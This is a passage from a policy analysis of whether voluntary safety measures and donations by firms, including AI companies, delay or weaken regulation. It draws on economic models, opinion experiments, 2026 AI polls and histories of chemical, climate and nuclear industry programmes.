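Lutz and colleagues therefore warn against long delays between a legislature's decision to regulate and the rules taking effect, because firms can use the time to commit themselves. Their result also complicates the argument that voluntary tests of AI models make a strict law easier to write. Existing tests give legislators a starting point, but companies may have helped choose tests that are easy for them to pass.

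### When voluntary action invites regulation

Firms that go beyond the law can also make a stricter law more likely. In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008), the government would require a cleaner technology if it knew the technology was cheap, but only the firms know the cost. One firm can use it more cheaply than its rival and would profit from a rule that hurt the rival more, so the government cannot simply trust its claim that compliance is affordable. Adopting the technology before the law requires it is more convincing, because the firm would lose money by doing so if the technology were expensive.

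In Denicolò's numerical example, scaled so that each firm earns 100 under the old technology, a rule requiring the clean technology raises the efficient firm's profit to 156 and cuts its rival's to 25 if the technology is cheap. If it is expensive, a rule still raises the efficient firm's profit, to 127, but adopting the technology alone beforehand reduces it to 56. To mislead the government, the firm must therefore give up 44 before the rule to gain 27 afterwards. This is worthwhile only if profits after the rule matter more than about 1.65 times as much as profits before it, perhaps because the rule will last much longer than the wait for it. Below that ratio, only a firm with low costs adopts early, so the government can safely conclude from early adoption that a rule is affordable. Above it, a firm with high costs will sometimes adopt early too, and the government will sometimes impose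 a rule that does more harm than good.

Denicolò points to the oil company Arco, which developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California to base its new standards on it. The refiners' association strongly opposed the rules that the state introduced in 1992, but Arco supported them. A few firms came to hold more of the market after the rules tightened, which suggests that Arco may have gained at its rivals' expense. The chemical company DuPont similarly held patents on substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. In the mid-1980s it broke with other producers and began to lobby for tighter limits on CFCs.

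Denicolò acknowledges that this kind of signalling requires restrictive conditions. The firm must gain from the rule despite its own higher costs, the government must be too pessimistic about costs to act without the signal, and the firm must care enough about later profits. A law may also follow voluntary action without such signalling, because an attempt to pre-empt the law failed or only made it less strict.

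A firm's lobbying can help distinguish the two explanations. A firm trying to pre-empt a rule would prefer that it never pass, while a firm in Denicolò's model wants it to pass. The form of the voluntary action also affects how much regulators learn from it. If an AI company tests every model thoroughly before release and still makes money, regulators learn that rivals could probably do the same. They learn much less about what a testing rule would cost from a grant to a university.

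### Calculating the net value of a contribution

The effects in these models can be combined in a simple formula for the net value V of a contribution to safety:

V = aD − qTR − S

D is the harm that the funded work averts, and *a* is the work's additionality, from 0 to 1. R is the harm that a public measure would avert each year, T is the number of years by which the contribution might delay the measure, and *q* is the chance that it causes this delay. S is the harm from agenda distortion. D, R and S must be in the same units.

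Suppose an AI company pays for security work that averts $30 million of harm, half of which other funders would have averted anyway. A law would avert $40 million of harm a year, the company's contribution might delay it by one year, and there is no agenda distortion. In millions of dollars, D = 30, a = 0.5, R = 40, T = 1 and S = 0, so

V = 0.5 × 30 − q × 1 × 40 − 0 = 15 − 40q

The contribution breaks even when q, the chance that it delays the law, is 15/40, or 37.5%. Above that, it does more harm than good. In general, the break-even value of q is (aD − S)/(TR), which changes a good deal with the assumptions.

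| Change to the example | Break-even value of q |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.375 |
| All of the result is additional (a = 1) | 0.75 |
| A tenth of the result is additional (a = 0.1) | 0.075 |
| The delay would last three years (T = 3) | 0.125 |
| Agenda distortion costs $5 million (S = 5) | 0.25 |

The value of q cannot exceed the chance that the law would otherwise have passed on time. If the law in the example had only a 30% chance, V would still be positive, at 15 − 0.3 × 40 = 3, even if the contribution was certain to delay the law by a year. Critics who object that a company's money is pre-empting regulation therefore need to show that regulation was a serious prospect.

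R should include only the harm that the law would avert beyond what the funded work averts. If the security work has already reduced the danger, the law would avert less harm, as in Fleckinger and Glachant's model, and counting the same harm twice would exaggerate the loss from delay. Laws also cost money to enforce and obey. If those costs came to $10 million a year, R would fall to 30 and the break-even value of q would rise to 0.5. Both sides can gain in the model of Maxwell and colleagues because they avoid costs like these.

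Weakening a law can be worse than delaying it. Suppose legislators pass the law on time, but the contribution makes it 20% less effective for ten years. The loss is 0.2 × 40 × 10 = 80, as much as two years of delay, and the contribution now breaks even at a probability of only about 0.19. To account for unkept promises, D should be the harm the work actually averts, not the figure in the announcement.

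A contribution can also make q negative by bringing a public measure forward. A company might pay for a reliable test that regulators then require every developer to use or, as in Denicolò's model, show through its own conduct that a safety measure is affordable. If the security work in the example had a 20% chance of bringing the law forward by a year, q would be −0.2 and V would be 15 + 8 = 23. The contribution would be worth $8 million even if other funders would have paid for all of the security work anyway. But q may often be positive, since experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found that modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter rules.

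The formula has no term for the donor's motive, which matters only through its effect on the other terms. A company that mainly wants publicity may choose visible work that prevents less harm, which lowers D, or pay for something that other donors would have funded, which lowers a. A company that wants to stop a law may time its announcement for the week of the vote, which raises q.

A company's lobbying can also delay the law. That delay does not count against its safety contribution if the company would have fought the law just as hard and just as successfully without contributing. But if legislators listen to its lobbyists because it has paid for safety work, some of the delay does count, and q is higher.

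## Experiments and surveys on voluntary action and demand for regulation

Whether a company's safety work delays a law depends partly on how people react to the work. They may want a law less once companies have started to act, or the companies' action may convince them that the problem is serious. Researchers have tested this by describing companies' voluntary action to participants and measuring whether their support for regulation changed. The most detailed of these experiments concern the environment. The evidence on AI comes mainly from surveys about who should make the rules.

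### Support for strict rules after an industry volunteers

The Stanford researchers Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz surveyed people about six environmental issues in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They asked how strongly people supported a strict government rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a hypothetical *voluntary programme*, in which firms promise to do more than the law requires, and asked about the strict rule again.

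The programmes differed in *breadth* (the share of an industry that joins) and *depth* (how far each member goes beyond the law). In the packaging example, a broad programme included every company and a narrow one included half. Members of a deep programme used containers with 70% recycled content, compared with 30% in a shallow one.

The researchers presented these scenarios to three groups that press for environmental regulation: voters, activists and government officials. Audubon, a bird conservation organisation, helped with the study of activists, and the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment helped pay for the work.

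Even relatively modest programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, most of all when every company in the industry joined. The change among activists could matter more than the change among voters, because campaigns for regulation depend on committed people.

Some of the fall may come from asking the same question twice. People who read about a voluntary programme and then see the question again can guess what the researchers are interested in, and may feel that a new answer is expected. But people who read about a narrow programme also answered twice, and the effect was weaker. The difference between broad and narrow programmes is therefore more reliable than the size of either effect.

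The scenarios also told participants how many companies would join and what those companies would do, so participants did not have to decide whether to believe it. People may discount a similar promise from an actual company, so the experiments may overstate the effect. They could also understate it, since a few sentences in a survey are a weak substitute for years of advertising and news coverage.

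### Why shallow programmes can be enough

People are right to want a ban less if companies have already solved most of the problem. Worryingly, the number of companies taking part affected support for a ban more than how much each company did, as Malhotra (2019) explains in a summary of the research. An industry that wants only to weaken support for a packaging ban therefore has more reason to recruit every company than to raise recycled content from 30% to 70%.

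People may even respond most to the programme that does less. Suppose that all companies use the same amount of plastic and that those outside the programme use no recycled material. If half the companies reach 70% recycled material, the industry average is 35%. If all of them reach 30%, the average is 30%. The first programme does slightly more good, but the greater importance of broad participation suggests that the second would weaken support for a ban more.

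Malhotra suggests that people may see an industry-wide programme as a true substitute for a law, since a law would also apply to everyone. This is partly reasonable, because a programme that half the industry ignores leaves the worst companies free to carry on, and they may win customers from the companies that volunteered. But a programme that includes every company and requires little of them also leaves most of the problem in place, and study participants seem to have found that easier to overlook.

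The researchers also simulated how these changes in opinion might affect political outcomes. Supporters of the strict rule prevailed in 68% of cases without self-regulation, 16% with a broad but shallow programme, and 4% with a broad and deep one. The shallow programme thus achieved about four-fifths of the deep one's effect. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". The percentages apply to a simulated contest and should not be read as the chance that a real law passes.

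In the formula for a contribution's net value, a broad but shallow programme has a small D (the harm averted) and a large q (the chance of delaying a law), which is bad for the public. AI companies may find this combination unusually easy to achieve because a few companies build most of the leading models. Unlike a promise from a small packaging company, a joint pledge by four or five AI developers can look like action by the whole industry.

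As a remedy, Malhotra proposes that independent bodies audit what companies do and tell the public. The simulation gives this some support, since depth made some difference to the outcome. For AI, however, an auditor would have to explain how much a safety measure reduces the danger, which is much harder than reporting the recycled content of a bottle.

### When a company's example increases support for a law

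Other experiments found that corporate action can have the opposite effect. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, the legal scholars Dana and Nadler (2019) ran two studies of how people react when companies adopt politically contested practices, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. Northwestern University's law school and the American Bar Foundation supported the research. Dana and Nadler considered whether an announcement would make people think companies were already handling the problem, or alert them to a problem that needed a law. They found that announcements can increase support for legislation, and that the effect depends on a person's political orientation.

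Dana and Nadler asked about legislation requiring the same practices that companies had adopted, while Malhotra, Monin and Tomz asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary programme. If a large food company switches to cage-free eggs, it shows that the switch is affordable, and a law requiring cage-free eggs would mainly affect the companies that have not switched. The same switch could make a ban on all eggs look excessive. Both results could therefore be right, since the same person might become more supportive of the moderate law and less supportive of the strict one.

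This resembles Denicolò's model, in which a firm that adopts a clean technology early shows the government that a rule is affordable. In that model, governments learn from a firm's costs, whereas Dana and Nadler studied ordinary people, who may simply take a company's decision as an endorsement. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use such endorsements when explaining a proposed law to the public.

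Breadth may also explain some of the difference. An announcement by one or two companies is closer to a narrow programme than a broad one, and narrow programmes had a weaker effect on support in the Stanford experiments. Such an announcement leaves many companies for a law to regulate. Once every company has made the change, a law requiring it would add little except a guarantee that they keep it up.

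These findings suggest that how an AI company's safety work affects public support for regulation depends on the law being discussed. If a leading developer pays outsiders to test its models before release, people may become more willing to require such tests of every developer. They may also become less willing to support a ban on training more powerful models, because testing looks like a reasonable alternative. People who think testing is enough would welcome both changes, but the drop in support for a ban would be a serious loss to those who think only a ban would protect people.

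### Officials and legislators

Public opinion has to reach legislators before it can change the law. *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness* (Druckman and Valdes, 2019) reports a survey experiment in which US state legislators considered a message from a constituent. The experiment tested the effect of mentioning *private politics* in the message, meaning that citizens and activists press companies for change directly instead of relying on the government.

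Mentioning private politics made legislators less responsive. Republicans became less likely to say they would act on policy or change their position, and both Republicans and Democrats became less likely to engage with the constituent. Druckman and Valdes propose that legislators expect less credit for a change that companies might make anyway, and may consider themselves less necessary.

This explanation can hold even if legislators think a company's promise is inadequate, because they may still prefer to spend time on an issue where a new law would win them more gratitude. If so, proving that voluntary measures are weak might not be enough to restore their interest in a law. Campaigners who negotiate with AI companies could also weaken their own case for legislation by telling legislators about the negotiations.

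The legislators reported what they would do rather than casting actual votes. In practice they also hear from party leaders, lobbyists and officials, and a single message from a constituent may count for little. Still, the result matches the direction of the fall among the officials whom Malhotra and colleagues surveyed, even though the two experiments used quite different prompts. In the experiment with officials, companies had agreed to change, while in the one with legislators, a constituent mentioned that people were pressing companies directly.

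### Who should make the rules for AI

Evidence about AI comes from a different kind of experiment, a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), political scientists at the universities of Gothenburg and Stockholm, report one in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They ran it in December 2025 through the survey company Dynata.

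Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

People chose proposals from technology firms 2.9 percentage points less often than proposals from governments. They chose safety proposals 12.5 points more often than innovation proposals, so a rule's purpose mattered about four times as much as who made it. The estimates imply that people would choose a national safety rule developed by technology firms about 53% of the time, and a national innovation rule developed by a government about 44% of the time. A company that offers safety is therefore offering what people value most, though many would prefer the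 government to provide it.

The preference for government also varied a good deal between countries and uses of AI.

| Country or use | Change in the chance of choosing a proposal if technology firms develop it |
|---|---|
| China | −10.5 points |
| Germany | −5.7 |
| United Kingdom | −5.2 |
| United States | −2.8 |
| India | −1.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Brazil | +2.6 |
| South Africa | +3.0 (not statistically significant) |
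| Policing, all countries | −4.6 |
| Warfare, all countries | −3.4 |
| Workplace, all countries | −0.6 (not statistically significant) |

In some places, then, companies would face little public resistance to writing their own rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in Brazil and South Africa are more open to private authority because their states are less equipped to govern complex technology. People also seem to hold their opinions on the question fairly weakly. The preference for government was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third topics a person considered than in the first, which implies that it was only about half a point in the first.

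People who combined high education, high income and a professional or managerial job favoured government over companies by 8.6 points more than people with none of these, but favoured safety over innovation by 8.5 points less. If AI companies seek legitimacy mainly among influential people, their audience will be more sceptical of self-regulation but less insistent on safety.

None of this measures whether voluntary action reduces demand for a law. The experiment asked people who should make rules, with both options equally available. People can prefer that government make the rules and still stop pressing for a law once companies act voluntarily. To detect that change, Lundgren and Tallberg would have had to tell some people that AI companies were already acting and compare their answers with everyone else's.

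Regulation can also combine company and state action. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, studied such arrangements using a survey experiment in Switzerland. A similar experiment on AI would be useful, because a law can require companies to follow safety plans that they write themselves. Someone who dislikes pure self-regulation might accept that arrangement, or might still regard it as self-regulation.

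### Trust in AI companies

If safety work makes people trust AI companies, it could reduce their support for restricting those companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined this link in a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. The survey measured trust in the industry by asking people how much they trusted the companies involved in AI, and whether they thought that the creators of language models put safety over profits and that creators could control their AI systems.

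People who trusted the industry more were less supportive of slowing AI development. Support for a slowdown was about 0.4 points lower among people whose trust was one standard deviation higher (about 1.8 points on a seven-point scale), after controlling for demographics and trust in government and in AI itself. The same difference in trust was associated with a smaller reduction in support for bans on some advanced AI.

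When Bullock and colleagues also accounted for how dangerous people thought AI was, the link between trust and support for a slowdown halved, and the link with support for bans disappeared. One explanation is that people who trust the companies consider AI less dangerous and so see less need to restrict it. If so, a company could weaken demand for regulation by winning trust, even if its safety work did nothing to reduce the danger.

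The survey can't establish that order of events. People may trust the companies because they already think AI is safe, or a general optimism about technology may explain both opinions. Bullock and colleagues say experiments are needed to separate cause from effect. The survey also took place within months of ChatGPT becoming famous, when many people knew little about the companies.

Lundgren and Tallberg's later survey found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation. Average agreement was 5.3 out of 7. Their question was much broader than the earlier survey's, and a person can agree that AI needs regulation while having only light rules in mind. Trust in companies might weaken support for strict measures such as a slowdown without affecting support for regulation in general. That would fit the experiments on environmental rules, but the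 two AI surveys covered different countries and years, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### American polls in June 2026

By mid-2026, American voters strongly favoured compulsory safety measures over voluntary ones. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the institute's own poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

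Such large majorities could withstand some loss of support. If news of a voluntary programme moved 10% of voters from required review to voluntary review, required review would still lead by 55% to 32%. The 10% is only an illustration, because the poll did not test how voters react to such news. The same shift would be more likely to change the result among voters aged 18 to 34, since only 50% of them preferred required review to begin with.

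Support for strict measures in the poll also depended on the alternative. A temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's had 63% support when the only other choice was no regulation, but 21% when the other choice was mandatory safety standards. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI-specific rules to data centres with safeguards.

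Many voters thus abandoned the strict option when a moderate one was available, a shift in the same direction as in the Stanford experiments. But the moderate option in the question about powerful AI was a legal requirement. The poll didn't measure how many people would abandon a ban for a company's promise, though the preference for required over voluntary review suggests that fewer would.

The wording probably increased support for standards. The question mentioned preventing AI from helping people make biological weapons and from escaping human control, while the option of no regulation placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. When the AI Policy Institute asked the question in several forms, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. It recruited voters from online panels that people choose to join, and weighted the answers to match the electorate.

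The polling company Verasight funded and ran a survey of 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, reported in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). In the survey, 43% thought that regulations proposed by the AI industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public, and 15% thought the two motives were equal. The remaining 33% were unsure or did not know enough to say. Among people who gave a view, nearly two-thirds thought the proposals were mainly for the companies' benefit.

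Suspicion this widespread should make it harder for companies to win trust by announcing safety measures. Those measures may still reduce demand for a law, because people can believe both that a company acted selfishly and that it reduced the danger. A homeowner who thinks a factory installed filters only to avoid a lawsuit may stop complaining about the smoke anyway. The question was also about proposed regulations, and people may judge a grant to a hospital or university more kindly.

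Verasight found that 89% of adults supported compulsory disclosure of safety tests, and the same share supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Yet only 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagreed with companies about safety, while 16% would leave the decision to the companies and 35% were unsure. People give up nothing by supporting a measure in a poll, and many of these respondents may have given the subject little thought. They could keep telling pollsters that they want a law while voting on other issues, so a company's voluntary efforts might reduce political pressure for regulation without changing the polls much.

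### What nobody has tested about donations

No published experiment appears to have tested whether donations by AI companies change support for regulating them. The environmental experiments are an imperfect substitute because they studied self-restraint, in which a company changes the conduct that a law would regulate, as when a packaging company uses recycled plastic. An AI company can give $10 million to a university without changing how it trains or releases models.

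People who notice this difference should reduce their demand for regulation less after a grant than after self-restraint. But the environmental experiments suggest that many people pay more attention to who takes part than to how much the participants do. A small joint fund backed by every major developer might therefore weaken demand for regulation more than a large grant from one company.

Safety grants could also increase demand for a law. A company that pays for defences against AI-designed diseases tells the public that such diseases are a serious possibility. In the survey by Bullock and colleagues, perceived danger was the strongest predictor of support for restrictions. With the other attitudes held constant, support for a slowdown rose by 0.49 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived danger, and fell by 0.14 for each standard deviation of trust in the industry.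 If these links were causal, a grant that raised trust would leave support for a slowdown unchanged if it also raised perceived danger by about 0.3 times as much.

Some donations may replace public spending more than regulation. A grant to improve hospitals' cyber defences pays for work that a government might otherwise fund, so voters could become less willing to fund it through taxes while remaining just as keen to regulate AI models. The experiments and polls on voluntary action have focused mainly on support for regulation. An experiment on donations would need to measure support for public spending as well.

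Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a safety grant, a company's decision to delay a risky model, a gift to an unrelated cause, or nothing at all. They could also vary the size of the grant and whether one company or the whole industry took part. They would then ask about specific laws, public funding, trust and perceived danger, preferably without asking the same questions beforehand. They could ask again a month later to see whether any effect lasted, and invite people to write to their representative to test whether the reading affected behavior as well as stated opinions.

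## Records of voluntary safety programmes in chemicals, nuclear power and gambling

The opinion experiments asked people about hypothetical voluntary programmes, but several industries have run real ones, some for decades, and economists have compared the firms that joined with those that did not. The same three questions apply to each programme: whether harm fell by more than it would have anyway, whether public rules became weaker or arrived later, and what explains those results. Most of the programmes asked firms to change their own conduct. British gambling companies instead paid other organisations to study and treat gambling harm, so their programme is the closest parallel to a safety grant from an AI company.

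### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careless firms damaged the reputations of careful ones too. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

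The code contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for pollution. Companies had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, and in the first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry. Firms therefore have a reason to set up a programme together, but each also has a reason to leave the work to the others.

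King and Lenox tested the code with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The 130 firms that were members in 1990 were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size, sector and year.

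Firms whose plants were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than other firms, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but that method relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They concluded that the code had probably not helped, but were more cautious about claiming that it had done harm.

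Toxic emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry, so looking only at members would have made the programme seem successful. After 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, it helped reduce non-members' emissions, but comparing them with members counts that benefit against the programme.

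A further problem is that firms that join may find it harder or easier to cut pollution for reasons unrelated to the code. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed this by using the fact that a firm joins on behalf of all its plants. If local officials pressed Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, Dow would have more reason to join, and joining would also make its Louisiana plant a member, although nothing had changed there. The study used conditions at a firm's other plants to predict whether a given plant would be a member, and then estimated how membership affected pollution at that plant.

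In data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated effect of joining was equivalent to losing about four years of progress. The method would give misleading results if, for example, Dow used what it learned from reducing pollution in New Jersey to reduce it in Louisiana. The size of the effect also depended on the data and measure used. In an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and found increases of 7–9% in air pollution only in some versions of the analysis. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that the programme increased it.

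The same two economists found a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), which estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which compared member plants with similar non-members, estimated that it prevented only 0.66 for every 100 plants. Even on that lower estimate, the programme saved $180 million a year.

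A likely explanation is that accidents hurt the company as well as its neighbours. An explosion stops production and makes the news, and Bhopal had shown how badly an accident could damage an industry's reputation. Routine emissions are less noticeable, and the company may gain little by cutting them. Concern for reputation can therefore lead a company to prevent the harms that people notice but not others from the same factory.

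Michael Givel, who studied the trade association's confidential documents, argued that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If that was its aim, it failed at first. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act's rules on hazardous air pollutants in 1990, a year after the code began, and in 1992 the government issued a rule on preventing chemical accidents. However, the main law on the safety of chemicals themselves went without major reform from 1976 to 2016. The studies of emissions and accidents cannot show whether Responsible Care contributed to that delay.

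The chemical industry's programme spread much faster than evidence about it. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions by 2000. The American association made independent certification compulsory only in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Andrew King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. They could check the industry's claims without its help because a law already required factories to publish their emissions.

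### Lighter inspection for volunteers

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began 33/50, a programme with clearer targets. It aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The agency eventually invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined. Participants faced no penalty for missing the targets or leaving. By the agency's figures, the country reached the final goal a year early.

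That success was partly due to how the agency measured it. The baseline year was three years before the programme began, so reductions in those years counted towards the goal. An international treaty was also phasing out two of the chemicals. Between 1990 and 1996, members cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59.3%, while other firms reporting the same chemicals cut theirs by 42.9%. Even if the programme caused the whole difference between the two groups, most of the members' reduction would have happened without it.

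Economists using the same federal data have reached different estimates of how much joining a voluntary programme reduced firms' pollution. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied 319 manufacturing firms and adjusted for differences between those that joined and those that did not. They estimated that joining reduced a firm's releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, with at least 70% of that reduction coming in the first year. An earlier study by Khanna and Damon had put the total reduction below 19%.

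Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, found no effect. They studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had all joined, and the plants that had also made their own commitments did no better than the rest. Because every company had joined, this comparison avoids any difference between companies that join and companies that do not. However, if a company that joined cleaned up all its plants equally, the comparison would show no effect even though the programme had worked. Bi and Khanna included plants whose companies had not joined, and found that participation reduced emissions. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) observe that scholars who think voluntary programmes work and scholars who think they do not are equally convinced.

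Innes and Sam also examined how members benefited. The EPA had said officially that it would neither scrutinise firms more for staying out nor give them relief for joining. Yet by 1995, according to one of their models, members' plants received 37% fewer inspections under the Clean Air Act than they would have otherwise. In another model, the chance of an inspection fell by 26%. The plants were also 44% less likely to face enforcement action, such as an order to comply or a lawsuit. These estimates account for the plants' lower emissions, so the relief exceeded what they would have received just for being cleaner.

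Firms seem to have expected this. A company that had faced enforcement action in the two years before the programme was about 12 percentage points more likely to join. Companies operating in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were also more likely to join. This fits the model in which firms volunteer to discourage citizens from organising.

Innes and Sam regard the exchange as a good one because pollution fell and regulators saved money, but their conclusion depends on their own estimate of the fall in emissions. If Vidovic and Khanna are right that participation achieved nothing, regulators gave up perhaps a third of their inspections at these plants in return for a promise. Because this required no change in the law, someone who looked only for weaker or later legislation would miss it, as would a voter who still supported strict rules.

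### Climate pledges in America and Germany

American electricity companies openly wanted to avoid a law. In 1993 President Clinton promised to return the country's greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration was considering limits with tradable permits. The industry and the Department of Energy responded with a programme called Climate Challenge. Each company chose its own commitment and could leave without penalty. The department wrote on its website that effective voluntary action might "negate the need for legislation or regulation".

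*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compared 62 companies that joined a voluntary programme at its official launch in March 1995, 21 that joined later and 49 that never joined. Between 1996 and 2000, the companies that joined at the launch cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than non-members, but members as a whole did not. The size of the launch members' reduction is unclear, because the article gives it as 14.1% but illustrates it with a fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, which is about 70%.

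The companies that joined at the launch were under more pressure. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, to spend more on dealing with regulators and to be among the largest sellers in their state. They had also already invested more in controlling air pollution, whereas companies that joined later had invested less than those that never joined. By then, staying out had become embarrassing, and a company could avoid criticism for it by signing up, whether or not it then did anything. Nine months after the launch, for example, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters partly because it had not joined.

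Delmas and Montes-Sancho ask why companies that make an effort tolerate those that don't. One possible reason, they suggest, is that a large programme with some idle members may be more useful to the industry than a smaller one in which everyone works. This is consistent with the finding of Malhotra and colleagues that a programme's breadth reduces support for strict rules more than its depth does. In Climate Challenge, the early members supplied most of the depth, while the late ones added breadth.

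The United States did not limit power companies' carbon dioxide emissions in the 1990s, but Delmas and Montes-Sancho did not test whether the programme was responsible. The programme may have done little to delay such limits, because in 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that did not also bind developing countries, which suggests that a strict law was unlikely to pass anyway.

The exchange was more explicit in Germany, where the main industry associations promised in 1995 to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2005. In return, the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax (Delmas and Terlaak, 2002, *Regulatory Commitment to Negotiated Agreements*). The 1990 baseline made the target easier to meet, because Germany reunified that year and the closure of inefficient East German factories then reduced emissions for reasons unrelated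 to the promise.

In 1999, a new government introduced a tax on electricity and raised taxes on fuel, although manufacturers paid reduced rates. Voluntary action may therefore have delayed these taxes by a few years and weakened them for the firms that had volunteered. The change of government could also explain the timing, and manufacturers might have won the lower rates through ordinary lobbying.

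Delmas and Terlaak explain why it is hard to make bargains work in which firms cut emissions and the government agrees not to impose a rule. Firms will spend money on the cuts only if they believe that the government won't impose the rule anyway, and they will keep their side only if they believe that it will impose the rule if they fail. The government therefore needs the power both to withhold the rule and to impose it. In the United States, Congress, the courts, several agencies and the states share power over environmental policy, so a regulator can find it hard to make either the promise or the threat convincing.

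### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American power companies concluded that a bad accident at any nuclear plant could close every plant. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set standards and inspect one another's plants, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

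The institute sends a team to each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who know how a plant should be run and what problems managers try to hide. The institute grades the plant and privately tells the industry's chief executives how they compare. A bad grade is embarrassing, and it costs the company money because the companies' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires companies to be members of the institute.

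The institute can also rely on a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inspects plants itself and can shut them down. King and Lenox, who contrast the institute with Responsible Care, quote Joseph Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that the institute twice chose to share its assessments with the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

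Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much that power matters. The institute criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then condemned the company's management in a letter to its board, and the company's two most senior executives left early in 1988. Pressure from peers was more effective once the closure was costing the company money every day.

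Safety indicators improved a great deal. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which often follow a fault or an operator's mistake, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. Over the same period, the plants' output rose from 56% to 88% of what they could have produced at full power. Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

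How much of the improvement the institute caused is hard to tell, because every company joined at about the same time, leaving no similar American plants for comparison. After Three Mile Island, the commission also introduced many new requirements, including some for control rooms and emergency planning. Companies gained experience with plants that had been new in the 1970s. They also had a financial reason to prevent unplanned shutdowns even without the institute, since lost output costs a plant's owner a great deal. Serious accidents are too rare to show whether the institute made a difference, since even a badly run industry might go decades without one.

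Even this favourable case includes a delayed rule. In 1982 Congress told the commission to issue regulations on training nuclear plant staff. In 1985 the commission issued a policy statement instead and relied on the institute's own system for accrediting training programmes. Binding regulations came only after the campaign group Public Citizen sued. A federal court ruled in 1990 that Congress had required them, and the commission issued them in 1993. The public may have lost little by the delay, because the institute was improving training in the meantime and the eventual rule used its accreditation system.

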